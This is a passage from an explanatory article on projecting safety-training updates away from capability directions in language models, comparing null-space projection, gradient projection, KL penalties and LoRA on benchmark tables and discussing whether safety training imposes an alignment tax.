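and the layer treats the general text exactly as before. The updates that satisfy this condition form the null space of K.

In an invented example, a layer has two inputs, and general text activates only the first. Safety training would change the two weights by 0.3 and 0.4. Projection removes the change to the first weight and keeps the change to the second. General text with inputs (1, 0) then produces the same output as before training. For a harmful request with inputs (0.5, 1), the output changes by 0.4 instead of 0.55, so most of the safety update's effect on that request remains.

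Real inputs rarely leave any direction completely unused, so Niu and colleagues treated directions that general text barely uses as unused. They estimated K from 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code, then used reinforcement learning to train two chat models on about 11,000 safety examples. The table gives scores before and after training.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
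| HarmBench (harmful answers) | 7.5% → 0.2% | 13.8% → 0.5% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful answers) | 34.2% → 16.8% | 41.9% → 19.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8% → 63.6% | 71.7% → 71.7% |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 96.2% → 93.2% | 94.4% → 94.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.4% → 76.4% | 81.7% → 82.0% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 5.7% → 5.0% | 37.8% → 39.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.4% → 13.4% | 24.1% → 24.1% |

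Both models became much safer. Across the study's seven capability tests, Llama lost about 0.6 points on average and Qwen gained about 0.2. Llama's largest loss was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval. These scores don't match Young's description of mathematics and coding as the exceptions to the method's success.

Niu and colleagues compared the projection with a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning with neither made the models safe but badly damaged their general skills. The KL penalty prevented most of this damage but also severely weakened the safety gains, because it pulled the models back towards a less safe reference. The projection did better on safety while moving the parameters further than either of the other methods, so the direction of a change can matter more than its size.

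### What projection leaves behind

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* applies a similar idea to the gradients that update the parameters. It calculates gradients on small sets of helpfulness and truthfulness data, and uses them to build a set of perpendicular directions, U. It then replaces the safety gradient g with

g − U(Uᵀg)

which removes the part of g that would affect performance on those datasets, at least for a small step. The method recalculates U regularly because the relevant directions change during training.

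The next table shows the effect of supervised safety training followed by preference training. The first two tests measure safety, and higher scores are better on all tests. AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately altered text.

| Model and test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, StrongReject | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildChat | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
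| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGLUE | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvGLUE | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |

Projection recovered nearly all of Qwen's loss on IFEval but less than two-thirds of Llama's. It recovered only about half of Qwen's loss on AdvGLUE and lowered its MMLU score. Llama also lost part of its safety gain, especially on WildChat, which suggests that the directions the projection removed had helped make it safer.

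The paper's main result is that projection raises Qwen's average gain over the original model from 34.0% to 42.7%. This figure averages percentage changes on ten tests, and 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement come from SimpleQA, a factual test. Projection raised the SimpleQA score from 0.5% to 3.0%, which is a large percentage change because the original model scores only 3.3%.

The choice of general data also matters. After preference training alone, Qwen's SimpleQA score was 1.6%. Protecting only the helpfulness direction raised it to 1.9%, while protecting only the truthfulness direction raised it to 3.2%. Safety training can apparently interfere with one capability but not another, so whether safety and competence overlap may depend on the capability.

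### Low-rank safety training

LoRA limits an update to a small number of directions, which might reduce the damage to capabilities. Young cites a 2025 study by Mou and colleagues in which safety training with LoRA kept capabilities within 1% of their original level. Young argues that an update with 8 randomly oriented directions in a space of 4,096 would cover about 0.2% (8/4,096) of a given capability direction.

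But training changes the weights in directions that reduce the loss, not at random, and these may be the same powerful directions that Ponkshe and colleagues found. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tested LoRA with the same two stages of safety training. Llama's StrongReject score reached 99.9, but its IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 16.8 and its MMLU score from 71.1 to 61.2. Qwen's IFEval score fell from 64.3 to 29.4. With preference training alone, Qwen lost less than 3 points on IFEval and almost nothing on MMLU. A low-rank update can therefore be nearly harmless or very damaging, depending on the training.

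### Measuring the sign

When a projection makes a model much safer with almost no loss of capability, safety and general skills probably overlap little. This is evidence against a large alignment tax, and equally against a large bonus, because either would require a safety update to affect capability substantially.

This argument has limits. In Young's geometry, even if a projection kept 95% of the possible safety gain, the cosine of the angle between safety and capability could still be as high as 0.31 or as low as -0.31. Niu and colleagues' method also moved the parameters further than ordinary training did, which may have made up for any safety that the projection removed.

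Projection can also hide a bonus. It removes the part of a safety update that affects general skills whether that part would harm them or help them. The measurement that would tell us which is the dot product of the safety and capability gradients, with its sign. If a small safety step has size η, the loss on a capability test changes by about

−η (g_safety · g_capability)

If η is 0.01, a dot product of 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.002, improving the model, while a dot product of −0.2 raises the loss by the same amount. The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* already calculates signed products of this kind at every step, so researchers could record them for each capability with little extra work.

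A positive product would show that a small step towards safety improves a capability. To predict whether anchoring a model to a safety-trained reference would help, researchers would also need to know whether training on the new task pushes the model away from safety. They could take the fine-tuned model, reverse only the ground it lost along the safety direction, and test its capabilities again. The control would again be a movement of equal size in a random direction.
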